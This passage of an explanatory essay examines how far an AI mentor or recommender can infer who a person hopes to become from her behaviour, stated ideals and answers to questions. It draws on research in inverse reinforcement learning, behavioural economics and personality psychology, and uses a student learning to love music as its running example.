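(0.3/0.7) × 1 = 0.3/0.7.

The probability that she is an aspirant is still 0.3. Each kind of student misses a class with probability 0.1, so neither a missed class nor another 1,200 attended classes would change it.

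The ratio is exactly 1 only because the example gives both kinds of student the same attendance rate. If aspirants attended with probability 0.95, attending twelve classes in a row would raise the probability that Jane is an aspirant to about 0.45. People who hope to love music may well attend a little more often. But the system would have to learn this from other evidence, such as earlier students whose hopes it knew, because Jane's attendance alone couldn't show it.

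### When an observer can recover the reward

Cao and colleagues also prove that observers can sometimes identify a reward from behaviour, apart from an added constant. They can do so if they see how people with the same reward behave under two discount rates, or in two environments that respond differently to people's actions, and the two rates or environments differ enough in the right respects.

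A change to the course can distinguish the student who likes the lectures by 2.2 from the student who dislikes them by 1 but values where they lead at 3.2, even though the original log could not. Suppose a lecture now brings its later benefits only half of the time, while the worth of those benefits and the pleasantness of the lectures stay the same. The student who likes lectures still attends 90% of the time. For the other student, the sum falls from −1 + 3.2 = 2.2 to −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, and her attendance drops to about 65%.

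A change in the environment that affects both aims equally does not separate Brad from Jane. If both value the later benefits at 3.2, and the change halves the chance of the grade and of the music, both of them fall to 65%. To separate them, the environment has to change in a way that affects one aim and not the other. Offering notes that secure the grade without any listening would do this. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can put the agent in any environment needs only a few environments to remove experimental unidentifiability. An observer who has only a log of whatever happened to come up cannot choose the environments.

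These recoveries require strong assumptions. The theorem on two environments assumes that the observer knows how random the agent is, how much it discounts the future and what its actions lead to. If the two environments are too alike, small errors in estimating the policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. With enough data from many people, an engineer might meet these requirements fairly well.

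Jane's case is harder, since the theorem requires the reward to stay the same in both environments and she is trying to change hers. If she attends more after the college changes the course, the new version may suit her existing tastes, or she may have begun to like music. Cao and colleagues also observe that nobody can identify the reward in a situation the agent never reaches, because there is no behaviour there to observe. Jane has not yet heard a quartet as someone who loves quartets.

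*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines how much an observer can learn about a person who departs from the usual models. The observer relies on a behavioural model that turns each reward into a policy, and can't tell two rewards apart if the model gives the same policy for both. The paper applies this general rule to agents who don't discount the future at a steady rate, such as someone who plans every day to start practising tomorrow.

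*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the ambiguity that remains under each of the models researchers use most. It also gives exact conditions for how far a person can depart from a model before an observer who trusts it starts to draw false conclusions about the reward. A model therefore need not be perfect, but the paper also describes the real relationship between human preferences and behaviour as "practically impossible to fully capture with a simple model". An engineer can work out what would follow if Jane fitted a certain model, but can't determine from her log alone whether she does.

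### The case for revealed preference

Some philosophers of economics would question the search for something behind behaviour. On a strict version of revealed preference theory, saying that Jane prefers podcasts to quartets just describes a pattern in her choices, so she has no hidden preference for an observer to miss.

Critics usually reply that we can't interpret a choice without knowing the chooser's beliefs. If Jane goes to class because she wrongly thinks attendance counts towards her grade, we will misread her choice unless we know about her mistake. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) agrees that the theorist needs to know something about Jane's mind to describe the options she thinks she has, such as "going to a class that counts". But Thoma argues that the theorist can concede only this much and still treat preferences as facts about behaviour.

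Critics also object that if a preference is just a pattern in choices, it can't explain those choices, first because nothing explains itself and second because a good explanation should give causes. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that both objections rest on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She prefers a unificationist view, on which, roughly, a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under a few patterns. If one simple ranking covers hundreds of Jane's choices, we learn something by finding it, whatever is going on in her head.

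A defender of revealed preference could use these ideas to argue strongly against worrying about hidden hopes. If Jane would turn down notes that Brad would accept, their patterns of choice do differ, and the log is just too short to include the offer. The defender could also ask why a mentor should care about a supposed hope that wouldn't affect Jane's choices in any circumstances, and could add that a system claiming to serve wishes people never act on can use them to justify almost any interference.

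Lyngs and colleagues illustrate this last worry with an imaginary meeting at a technology company. Randy, the information architect, says that if people keep watching cat videos, the algorithm got it right, and that it would be disrespectful to decide for them that they need poetry. To deal with addiction, he says the company should occasionally ask users to what extent they are doing what they most want to do, given their options, and aim for high scores on that as well as heavy use. Harald, a user researcher, would rather minimise what people regret when they look back. Nichola, the company's ethicist, replies that people may fail to regret a choice only because they don't appreciate what they missed.

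Her reply applies to Brad as much as to Jane. He may never regret leaving the class without a love of music, but that doesn't prove he wouldn't have been glad to have one. It also doesn't give anyone grounds to say he hoped for one, so Randy's caution about interference still applies.

The defence of revealed preference works better as an account of preferences than as advice for building a user model. Jane's hope would plausibly show in some of her possible choices, but a course log contains only a few of the choices she has actually made. Even a complete list of what she would choose today describes her as she is now, and the person she hopes to become would choose differently.

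### Heavier use with lower benefit

Randy's argument also depends on people stopping when something no longer benefits them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explore what happens if people don't stop. They imagine a platform that tries to benefit its users but can measure only how much they use it. Each user has an impulsive side, which may carry on to the next item, and a deliberate side, which weighs whether that item is worth the time.

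In a simple example with invented numbers, the first podcast episode of the evening is worth 3 to Jane, net of the time it takes. Each further episode is worth −1 to her, because she would rather be doing something else. After each episode, there is a chance that she will start another on impulse. Otherwise, she stops.

| Chance that impulse starts another episode | Average number of episodes | Average benefit to Jane |
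|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 4/5 | 5 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

As the podcasts become harder to put down, Jane listens to more of them and gets less out of the evening. A platform that measured benefit by listening time would count each step as an improvement. In the last row, she would be better off never opening the app, and she deletes it if her deliberate side still controls that decision. Kleinberg and his co-authors find the same pattern in their fuller model, where changes to a platform can raise use steadily until people abruptly quit.

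Heavy use is not always a bad sign in the model. Use and benefit rise together if the platform can increase use mainly by offering things that people value on reflection, which depends on the content it has to choose from. But the number of episodes played doesn't show whether this is happening. Someone who valued each of five episodes at 1 would also play five, and would be satisfied afterwards.

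*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) explores a similar idea with a simulated agent that tries to meet a series of needs, from shelter and safety up through belonging and esteem to self-actualization. In one environment, whatever attracts the agent most also satisfies it best. In the other, Lehman adds sources of belonging that attract the agent strongly but satisfy it slowly, as he thinks some social media do. He hypothesizes that the agent will then spend more time on these sources and flourish less.

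Lehman's argument and the platform model both assume a gap between attraction and benefit, so they can show that heavier use may go with lower benefit, but not how often it does in real life. Lehman suggests that in most settings a model based on choices and a richer model of human needs will agree. He expects trouble in cases like Jane's because growth is usually less comfortable than habit. A system that gives people more of whatever they keep doing will therefore tend to favour the podcast.

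A common remedy is to look for considered preferences, which Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) define in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. They note that many people complain about the anger in online debate but still click on posts that provoke it. Considered preferences would describe those people better than their clicks do, and might also explain why Jane regrets her fifth podcast. But adequate information about quartets would have to include what it is like to love them, which Jane does not know.

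### What "cannot" means

Nobody can infer who Jane hopes to become from a passive record of her behaviour without further assumptions. A music teacher might look at the same log, notice that Jane replayed one slow movement four times, and rightly suspect that she wants more than good grades. The teacher would be relying on years of experience with other students and assuming that Jane resembles them.

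Collecting different behaviour can fill gaps in the log, but we need better assumptions to interpret that behaviour. For example, we could offer Jane notes if the log doesn't show how she responds to such an offer. If she refused, we would naturally take it to mean that she wanted to do the listening, but Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational student would also refuse the notes, because she wanted them.

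## Which behaviour does carry evidence of a hope

People normally assume that students mostly go for what they want, and so they disregard the anti-rational student. On that assumption, Jane's hope should affect some of her choices, because she is working towards a value that Brad doesn't care about acquiring. A choice is good evidence of her hope if students like her make it much more often than students like him.

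### Offering the grade without the listening

The mentor could offer every student notes that secure the grade without any listening. Suppose that aspirants refuse the notes with probability 0.7 and grade-seekers with probability 0.1. The numbers are invented, and 30% of the students are aspirants, as before. In a class of 100, the offer would divide the students like this:

| | Refuse the notes | Take the notes |
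|---|---|---|
| 30 aspirants | 21 | 9 |
| 70 grade-seekers | 7 | 63 |

Of the 28 students who refuse, 21 are aspirants, so a refusal raises the probability that a student is an aspirant from 0.3 to 0.75. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.1 = 7 raises the odds from 3:7 to 3:1, which is the same result. Twelve weeks of perfect attendance had not changed the probability. If a student takes the notes, the probability falls to 9/72, or 0.125. An aspirant may still take them because she is behind in another course that week, or because she tells herself that she will do the listening in the holidays.

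Before using the test, somebody would have to measure how often each kind of student refuses, which again requires earlier students whose hopes are already known. Grade-seekers may also have their own reasons to refuse. Brad might suspect a trap, think of the notes as cheating or doubt that an AI system's notes would get him an A. If 40% of grade-seekers refused for such reasons, the ratio would drop to 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and a refusal would raise the probability only to about 0.43. The mentor could reduce this problem by having the lecturer approve the notes and showing students how well earlier classes did with them.

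Another refusal would raise the probability to about 0.95 if it multiplied the odds by 7 again. But a Brad who thinks the notes are cheating will refuse them every week, so repeated refusals add less evidence than that. The mentor also can't tell from a refusal which kind of aspirant it is helping. Wolfson's guilty student, who feels she ought to love music, might refuse more firmly than the curious one.

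### What the test costs

The test most harms the nine aspirants who take the notes, because they miss the listening that would have changed them. The mentor could avoid this by asking students what they would do if offered notes, but their answers would be self-reports.

A gentler version would offer a choice between two study aids that take equally long and help equally with the exam. One lists the examiner's likely questions, and the other explains what to listen for in each movement. An aspirant who picks the first in a bad week loses very little. But Brad loses nothing by picking the second, and if he chooses more or less at random, the ratio is only 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The original offer separates the students better because Brad would have to do many hours of unwanted listening if he refused it.

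Teachers often arrange such choices, for example by mentioning a concert that won't be on the exam, and few people would call that manipulative. A mentor's test becomes manipulative when it relies on deceiving the student or exploiting a weakness. The mentor would be deceiving Jane by offering notes that don't exist, and exploiting a weakness by waiting until eleven o'clock on the night before an essay is due because, judging by the log, she gives in to most things at that hour. Remarking that serious listeners don't need notes would push her the other way, and it would also spoil the evidence, because she might then refuse the notes to look serious.

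Whether to keep a test secret is harder to judge. Jane will probably act more naturally if she doesn't know that an offer is a test, but she may feel tricked when she finds out. The mentor could ask her at the start of term whether it may sometimes make offers partly to learn what she wants, without announcing each one. Some students would then change their behaviour to impress the mentor, which would weaken the test. That seems better than deceiving someone who relies on the mentor for months.

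### Effort and payment

Some informative situations arise on their own. If Jane plays the quartet in the week after her marks come out, she isn't doing it for the grade, but someone who already loved music would play it then too. A student who stops after four minutes, apparently bored, and tries again on Tuesday would give better evidence of a hope. She is making an effort now for something later, and it can't be the grade.

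It could still be something other than a love of music. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) analysed the attendance records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. They treat a visit as effort now for better health later, so a member who keeps coming presumably values the later benefit. But Callard's woman who joined a gym for her health could have the same attendance record as someone trying to learn to love training as an athlete does.

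A lack of effort is even harder to interpret. Members who paid the full monthly fee themselves came 4.36 times a month in their first six months, and those still enrolled came 3.63 times a month in the next six. Some may have stopped caring, while others may have cared as much as before but found it hard to leave the house.

These gym members paid over $17 per visit on average, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. The extra spending may have reflected a hope of becoming people who exercise, but it isn't clear evidence of one.

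DellaVigna and Malmendier think it more likely that most of them expected to come more often than they did. In a separate survey of 48 people at a shopping mall, gym users predicted an average of 9.5 visits for the following month, compared with 4.17 in the clubs' records. At $10 each, 9.5 visits would cost $95, so a $70 monthly contract would look like a bargain. A bad forecast is therefore enough to explain buying the contract, without any wish to become someone with different values. Pressure from sales staff could also explain some of the purchases.

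Some members may have wanted the fee to motivate them to go. The researchers asked the same 48 people to suppose they would go five times a month, which would cost $50 with the pass, and 18 still preferred the $70 contract. The researchers warn against relying too much on hypothetical answers, but a few of these people may have wanted to commit themselves to going.

People can also keep paying long after their reason for paying has gone. On average, full-price members kept their contracts for more than two full months after their last visit and paid $187 in fees during that time. If Jane's subscription to a concert-streaming service is still running in May, the mentor shouldn't assume that she still hopes to use it.

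### Choosing to be bound

Someone who gives up options in advance seems to reveal more than someone who only pays. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) designed a savings account for a Philippine bank. The account restricted clients' access to their own money. They surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and, a month later, offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28.4%) opened one.

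An obvious reason to accept is that you expect to be tempted and want to stop yourself from giving in. The results partly support this. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) reports that women in the Philippine study were more likely to take the account if their answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards.

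If Jane asked the mentor to block her podcasts on quartet nights, she would be acting against one of her own wants, and the course log contains nothing like that. But Brad might ask for the same block in the week before the exam. Asking for such a block is evidence of a conflict between a present temptation and a longer-term aim, but that aim can be as ordinary as saving for a new roof. If Jane asked for a block during the summer holidays, that would be better evidence of a hope, because she would have no grade to protect.

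The offer may also affect how people see themselves. According to *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL, the account led women who had initially favoured present consumption to describe themselves later as disciplined savers. If a mentor offered Jane a block and then asked whether she was serious about music, her answer might partly reflect the offer.

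More seriously, people accept commitments for reasons unrelated to self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. Participants could take contracts that penalised them for missing a target and paid nothing for meeting it. About half of those who took a contract to go to the gym more also took one to go less. It is hard to see how both contracts could serve the same person's hope.

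Other results from the experiment also count against the usual interpretation. People who took the contracts were not noticeably more prone to time inconsistency, the tendency to plan one thing and later do another. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave participants information that made them more aware of this tendency. Yet Carrera and colleagues also report that the contracts for more visits increased exercise. So a commitment can change what someone does even if accepting it is poor evidence of what they hope for.

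This noise can make an acceptance much weaker evidence. Suppose that 40% of aspirants and 5% of grade-seekers would accept a block on podcasts because they wanted its effect. The likelihood ratio is 8, and one acceptance raises the probability that a student is an aspirant from 0.3 to 0.77. Now suppose that 30% of both groups say yes to any contract and the rest accept at the original rates. Then 58% of aspirants and 33.5% of grade-seekers accept, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and the probability rises only to 0.43.

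The gym experiment also suggests a remedy. The mentor could separately offer the opposite contract, one that blocks the quartets. If only the indiscriminate students accept it, the ratio returns to 8 among students who accept the podcast block and turn down the quartet block. The same check would help with the shortcut test, because if Jane turns down the notes, a concert ticket and everything else the mentor offers, her refusal of the notes may show only that she dislikes its offers.

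### Items saved for later

A playlist for some other day is a much milder commitment, since Jane can ignore it without penalty. Milkman and colleagues studied something similar in four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted to rent. They could have three at home at a time and paid no late fees. The list therefore recorded what they chose for later, and the return dates roughly showed what they chose to watch on a given night.

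The researchers contrast "should" films, such as documentaries, whose benefits come mostly later, with "want" films, such as action films, which people mainly enjoy at the time. Across 101,545 rentals, the same customer tended to keep a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation closer it was to the "should" end of the researchers' scale. The difference was largest between films at the extremes. Their model predicts that a customer will keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about a campaign in Papua New Guinea, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

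Customers were also slightly more likely to return two films in reverse order when the first one they rented was more of a should film than the second (13.3% of pairs, against 11.3% when it was less of one). This difference is too small to tell us much about one person. The two kinds of pair were almost equally common, so if we saw a customer return two films in reverse order and guessed that she had rented the one that was more of a should film first, we would be right about 54% of the time. When the researchers analysed customers individually, only 55% tended to keep should films longer.

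The scores came from outside raters and from a statistical model based on things like genre and age, so they don't describe any particular renter. Someone who loves war documentaries may have rented *Kokoda Frontline* for fun.

As customers gained experience, they became less inclined to put off the should films and rented no fewer of them. This is better evidence that the lists meant something, because we might expect customers who added those films only to flatter themselves to stop adding them. Milkman and colleagues think customers learned to manage their present bias.

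They also surveyed 121 people who had rented a should film before a want film but returned it later. About 65% said the want film was more appealing when the moment came, and 31% said they were keeping the should film until they were in the mood. Jane may have left a quartet unplayed on her playlist for a month for either reason. Saving it suggests that she would ideally like to hear it, but Brad could save the same quartet without intending to become someone who loves it.

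### Learning ideals from other people's answers

One saved item is weak evidence, but a system could look at reactions to many items and learn from other people what such reactions usually go with. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, did this with news articles.

The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about articles. For each post, people rated on separate sliders how likely they were to read the article straight away and to save it for later. They also rated how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict the actual and ideal ratings for ten of the articles from the slider answers for the other 42. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

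The ideal ratings record people's stated ideals, which the course log did not. With ratings from enough people, a model can learn which reactions tend to accompany which ideals. Using it to infer a newcomer's ideals requires assuming that she resembles those people.

The predictions were useful but rough. For people left out of the training data, the root mean square error on a 100-point scale was 29.93 points for actual preferences and 29.52 for ideal ones. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large mistakes. The model's top choice among the ten articles was one of the person's top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random choice.

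Personalisation also helped less with ideals than with actual preferences. The article that the model chose for each person's ideals got an average ideal rating of 68.3, compared with 65.1 if everyone had been given the article with the highest average ideal rating. For actual preferences, the figures were 59.1 and 52.5. So the models' predictions captured fairly little of how one person's ideals differed from everyone else's.

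In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. They were randomly assigned to get the article that the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or one chosen at random from the ten. Both personalised methods beat the random one on every measure. The main comparison, between actual and ideal recommendations, covered the 2,504 people for whom the two differed. For example, the model of ideals was more likely to pick personal finance tips, and the model of actual preferences was more likely to pick a paternity scandal.

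Participants chose to read either the recommended article or a random one, but everyone then read the recommended one. The figures below are averages on a 7-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| | Recommendation based on actual preferences | Recommendation based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
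| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Khambatta and colleagues registered eleven predictions in advance, and ten held. The exception was that people who got actual-preference recommendations were no more inclined to read similar articles in future.

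This is good evidence that a system can serve people's ideals better by aiming at them, and that counting choices would have favoured recommendations that served those ideals less well. But the benefit was modest. The average rating of 3.91 is just below the middle of the scale, and people gave their ratings right after reading one short article.

The experiment is less informative about hopes because the models predicted ratings that people had given themselves. Even a perfect model could predict only what someone would say. The "behaviour" it learned from was also answers on sliders rather than real clicks or saves.

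An ideal about which articles to read also differs from a hope to acquire a value, because someone who would ideally read even-handed political reporting already knows roughly what it is and why it's worth reading. Researchers could instead collect students' hopes and train a model on them, but it would probably be best at recognising the hopes that many students share.

### Inferring motives from everything on a screen

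A record of everything someone does on a computer contains far more than 42 reactions. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search such records for motives. The goal is for an assistant to notice, for example, that a student who gets ChatGPT to do her homework also wants to master the subject.

Their app takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and one model turns the screenshots into plain descriptions of what she did. Another model searches a whole day's descriptions for patterns that recur or conflict, and writes a motive that could explain each one. The researchers call these explanations insights. The model then does the same with the insights from several days to find motives that persist.

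One observation can support several insights. If a user does a lot of administrative work and also volunteers for extra duties in her lab, the model may conclude that she overcommits herself. If it instead groups the administrative work with many unfinished urgent tasks, it may conclude that she is procrastinating productively. More context can therefore help the model choose between motives that fit a single observation equally well, when that context favours one of them.

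A full screen record might well separate Jane from Brad, because she may have told a friend about her daydream of the concert hall. But then the system would be relying on her own account of her hope. The same is true in the homework example, where the student has said that she wants to learn.

Zhao and colleagues tested the insights on nine people, who recorded their screens for at least four days. The participants rated the insights alongside statements from General User Models, an existing system that describes people's behaviour and preferences. On a scale from −3 to 3, the insights averaged 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for the other system's statements. For accuracy, the insights scored 1.30 against 1.72. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but with nine participants the study could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

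Twelve other people rated actions that an assistant proposed for their own tasks. Actions based on the insights scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on facts about the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

Participants were sometimes impressed, and one thought a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the same conclusion. But people can recognise themselves in statements that would fit almost anyone, and one insight the researchers list as accurate was that a participant pursued many commitments without a single clear focus. It would help to know how people rate insights written about somebody else.

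Some insights were clearly wrong or overdrawn. The system recorded one woman only during her spring break, and several of its insights described who she was that week. It presented the tension between another participant's research and his cooking with friends as a problem. He agreed that the tension existed but saw nothing wrong with it.

The evaluation tested present motives. To measure depth, the researchers asked whether a statement revealed something important about "who I am, not just what I do", which is different from who the person hopes to become. Some insights do mention aspirations, including one about a participant who "aspires to deeply engage with academic material" but relies on AI when short of time. That description could fit Jane or someone who admires deep engagement but will never act on it.

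Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the technique could be used for surveillance or persuasion, and they stress the need for explicit consent. They also suggest combining observation with interviews. A mentor that had Jane's consent could treat the insights as guesses to test. Suppose one insight is that she is curious about music and another is that she is trying to keep up with her concert-going friends. The mentor could mention a free concert on a night when none of those friends can come, and see whether she goes.

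## Asking people who they hope to become

A mentor could also ask Jane what she wants. Answering is much easier for her than refusing a shortcut, and she can talk about things that have never come up in her behaviour.

### The case for asking

*Guardian Angels* (2026), by the essayist and independent researcher Gwern Branwen, makes the strongest case for building a personal AI system around questions. Branwen uses "guardian angel" to mean a language model trained on one person's emails, chat logs and other writing until it can predict what she would say and choose. It copies her present personality, values and preferences, so that she can trust it about as much as she trusts herself. When it is unsure, it asks her and trains on her answer, so that it never has to ask the same question again.

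Branwen thinks questions are better than records partly because people rarely do unusual things, so a log of their days, like Jane's attendance record, soon stops revealing anything new.

A questioner can also choose what to ask. A system that learns from data arriving at random typically needs four times as much data to halve its error. With well-chosen questions, the error can shrink exponentially with the number of questions. For example, a mentor might want to know the longest piece that Jane would sit through, somewhere between 1 and 64 minutes. If it asks about half an hour first and then keeps halving the remaining range, it can find the answer to the nearest minute with six yes-or-no questions. It might never learn this from her listening log, because she may never have started anything longer than a pop song.

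He has tried something like this on himself. He gives a language model an essay or an interview and has it write many questions, with several hypothetical answers to each, and then pick the most interesting question. The models often find questions whose answers are hard to predict, and he says he frequently needs a break after answering one.

Branwen counts every minute the user spends answering questions as a loss. He wants the number of questions to fall until only a few hard ones are left each day. A developer who followed this rule would have no reason to reward return visits. Rewarding them is a danger for an aspirant, who ought to need less help over time.

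He leaves the work of self-development to the user, whose part is to turn herself into someone worth copying. The system should help her become herself and develop her ideals, but it should steer her only in ways that derive from her. This protects Brad well, since nobody will decide for him that he ought to love music.

Branwen founded a startup, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to pursue the idea, so he has a commercial interest in it. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a first prototype based on his own writing, so for now the case for it rests on his arguments and experience.

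The mathematics behind his optimism treats the user as an oracle, a source that gives the right answer whenever the system asks. Jane is nearly an oracle about how long she can sit still, but not about what she will come to love in music, and halving the range doesn't work if she can't say which half she is in. A perfect copy of her values would include the wish to love music, but would be no clearer than she is about what that means.

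Branwen could reply that the copy would also have a language model's knowledge of music and of how people learn to like it. Jane would only need to confirm that she has the wish, and the copy could work out the concerts and listening exercises itself. That would help a good deal, but it depends on Jane reporting that wish when she answers, and people also say they want to love music for reasons other than having the wish.

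### What an answer may express

In the second week of term, the mentor asks Jane who she hopes to become, and she says, "Someone who loves classical music." If she is an aspirant, she probably can't add much. Brad could say a lot more by paraphrasing the course brochure, so the mentor shouldn't treat a fluent description of the goal as a sign of a serious hope. The mentor would do better to ask Jane whether there is a moment in some piece that she would like to hear more in. Wolfson's curious student could name one straight away, even if she couldn't say what was good about it.

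Jane may instead be expressing a duty. The psychologist E. Tory Higgins distinguished the ideal self, which has the qualities someone hopes or wishes for in a person, from the ought self, which has the qualities someone thinks the person has a duty to have. That someone can be the person herself or somebody else, such as a parent. If Jane's mother gave up a career as a cellist to raise her, Jane might feel she owes it to her mother to love music.

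In Higgins's theory, people who fall short of the ideal self tend to feel disappointed or sad, while those who fall short of the ought self tend to feel guilty or anxious. The mentor could therefore ask Jane how she would feel if she gave up tonight and nobody found out. Relief would suggest that she is acting out of duty, while a sense of having missed something would suggest a hope. She may well feel both, and what began as a duty to her mother can become something she hopes for.

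Alternatively, she may just enjoy the daydream about the concert hall. Someone can return to a daydream like that for years without wanting to act on it. The mentor could ask what usually stops her from listening and what she might do about that on Thursday. Jane will probably have an answer, because she has already struggled with slow movements and has tried chocolate. A student who only likes the daydream has had no reason to notice what gets in the way. The mentor asks about the next step because neither student can describe very well the person she would eventually become, but Jane does know about the next step.

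Or Jane may want to please the mentor. It has earnestly asked who she hopes to become, and "someone with an A" sounds like the wrong answer. To find out, the mentor could have her choose between two sessions, so that picking one means giving up the other. It could say that it has time this week to prepare either an exam session or a session on the slow movement, and that both are equally good uses of the hour. It would then have to keep its word and prepare only the one she picks.

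Research on personality suggests how much people's answers depend on the form of the question. Psychologists often describe personality with five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) reports that on ordinary rating scales, about 85–95% of people say they want more of each. When researchers instead ask an open question, such as "Is there anything about your personality you would like to change?", about two thirds mention something. Hudson and colleagues asked 377 students which traits they wanted to work on over a semester and encouraged them to choose one or two. Emotional stability was the most popular, chosen by 60%, but only 29% chose openness and 19% agreeableness.

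People also say yes to longer lists. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) reports that participants in two online samples, totalling more than 9,500 adults, wanted on average to increase all 24 listed character strengths, including kindness, creativity and perseverance. They may all have been sincere, but a question that almost everyone answers the same way does little to separate Brad from Jane. If 95% of aspirants and 85% of grade-seekers agreed that they would like to love music, Jane's agreement would raise the probability that she is an aspirant only from 0.3 to about 0.32.

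Gander and Wagner also give a reason to doubt that such answers mostly express moral duty. People most wanted to increase the strengths more closely tied to well-being, and a strength's moral value didn't predict the wish to increase it. But a duty to one's mother to love the cello isn't quite a moral virtue, so the finding doesn't necessarily rule out answers that express that kind of duty. About a third of the participants in their first sample went on to receive training in the strengths they had most wanted to change, and Gander and Wagner expected people who had signed up for such a programme to answer more genuinely. The choice between the exam session and the slow movement relies on the same idea.

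### Whether people change as they say they want to

*Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) found in two 16-week experiments that people who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait tended to rate themselves higher on it over time, and to report more of the behaviour that goes with it. This suggests that a stated wish to change is not mostly politeness, because politeness shouldn't predict much.

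Hudson and Fraley randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that set three goals a week. They didn't assign the wish to change, so the finding about wishes is a correlation. A commentary from the British Psychological Society points out that something else, such as peer pressure, could have caused both the wish and the change. It adds that the personality results relied on self-reports and that nobody knew how long the changes would last.

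In one experiment, people who set weekly goals grew more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability than the control group did, but the other experiment didn't replicate this. Hudson and colleagues later suggested that many of the goals were too vague to be useful. "Be more social" is hard to act on or check, unlike a plan to invite two friends to lunch on Tuesday.

Hudson and colleagues, however, cite a 2015 study by Robinson and colleagues that found no link between the goals people stated and how their traits changed. The study measured those traits twice, a year apart, so perhaps the early growth had faded, or two measurements were too few to detect it.

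The largest analysis suggests that the link is real but small. *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* pooled the data that Hudson's and his collaborators' laboratories had collected up to May 2019, from 12 studies with 2,238 people. Goals predicted growth in all five traits. The effects were largest for extraversion and emotional stability, with people who had strong goals predicted to grow about 0.16 standard deviations more. In the 377-student sample, that would be about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale of extraversion. The pooling makes a chance result unlikely, but the studies all come from researchers who work together and use similar methods.

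Hudson and colleagues then asked whether the wish is enough without effort. For 15 weeks, their 377 students rated their personalities once a week and took on small challenges for the traits they had chosen. Someone working on extraversion might have to introduce herself to a stranger, and someone working on conscientiousness might tidy the icons on her phone. The students accepted one to four challenges each week and reported the following week how often they had done each one.

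Students who completed more challenges grew more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. According to the researchers' model, a student who completed two extraversion challenges every week would gain 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester, while one who completed none would decline slightly. Accepting challenges had no consistent effect on its own. Among students who completed the same number, those who had accepted more grew less.

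For those same three traits, choosing a trait at the start predicted growth in it of 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations a month. But the link nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many challenges each student had completed. They concluded that wanting to change isn't enough without acting on it.

That is useful advice for Jane. But a mentor that treats her answer as evidence should care more about the first result, that the choice predicted growth. It suggests that students who said they wanted to change were more likely to do the work, as we would expect if they meant it. It is less surprising that acceptance predicted little, since the students had to accept something every week whether they felt like it or not. Jane's "yes" to a mentor's suggestion may be equally weak evidence of what she wants.

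The study has weaknesses. Nobody randomly assigned students to complete more challenges, so those who were already becoming more outgoing may have found them easier. Only 115 students supplied data at the fifteenth measurement, and the more conscientious ones tended to take part for longer. The students also judged their own progress.

*Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experimental tests in which a randomly assigned treatment strengthened people's intentions relative to a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. So intentions seem to affect what people do, but behaviour changes considerably less than intentions do. If Jane sincerely says that she will play the quartet on Thursday and then doesn't, the mentor shouldn't conclude that she was lying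 or had stopped caring.

All of this evidence is about aims that people understand fairly well. The review chapter *Volitional personality change* notes that people usually want to change a trait to reach some external goal, such as becoming more extraverted to have better friendships. Researchers who ran a digital coaching trial had a similar impression of the people who join such studies. In Callard's terms, this is self-cultivation, like joining a gym for one's health.

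The trait closest to Jane's hope is openness to experience, which covers curiosity and an interest in beauty. In the 15-week study, students who had chosen to work on openness grew less in it than the others did, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. Completing more of the openness challenges, such as photographing beautiful objects, didn't help. This may be a quirk of one sample, since the pooled analysis found growth in openness too. But self-ratings could also mislead in Jane's case. As Callard would recognise, a student who starts to hear more in a quartet may also realise how much she had been missing, and give herself a lower score than she did in September.

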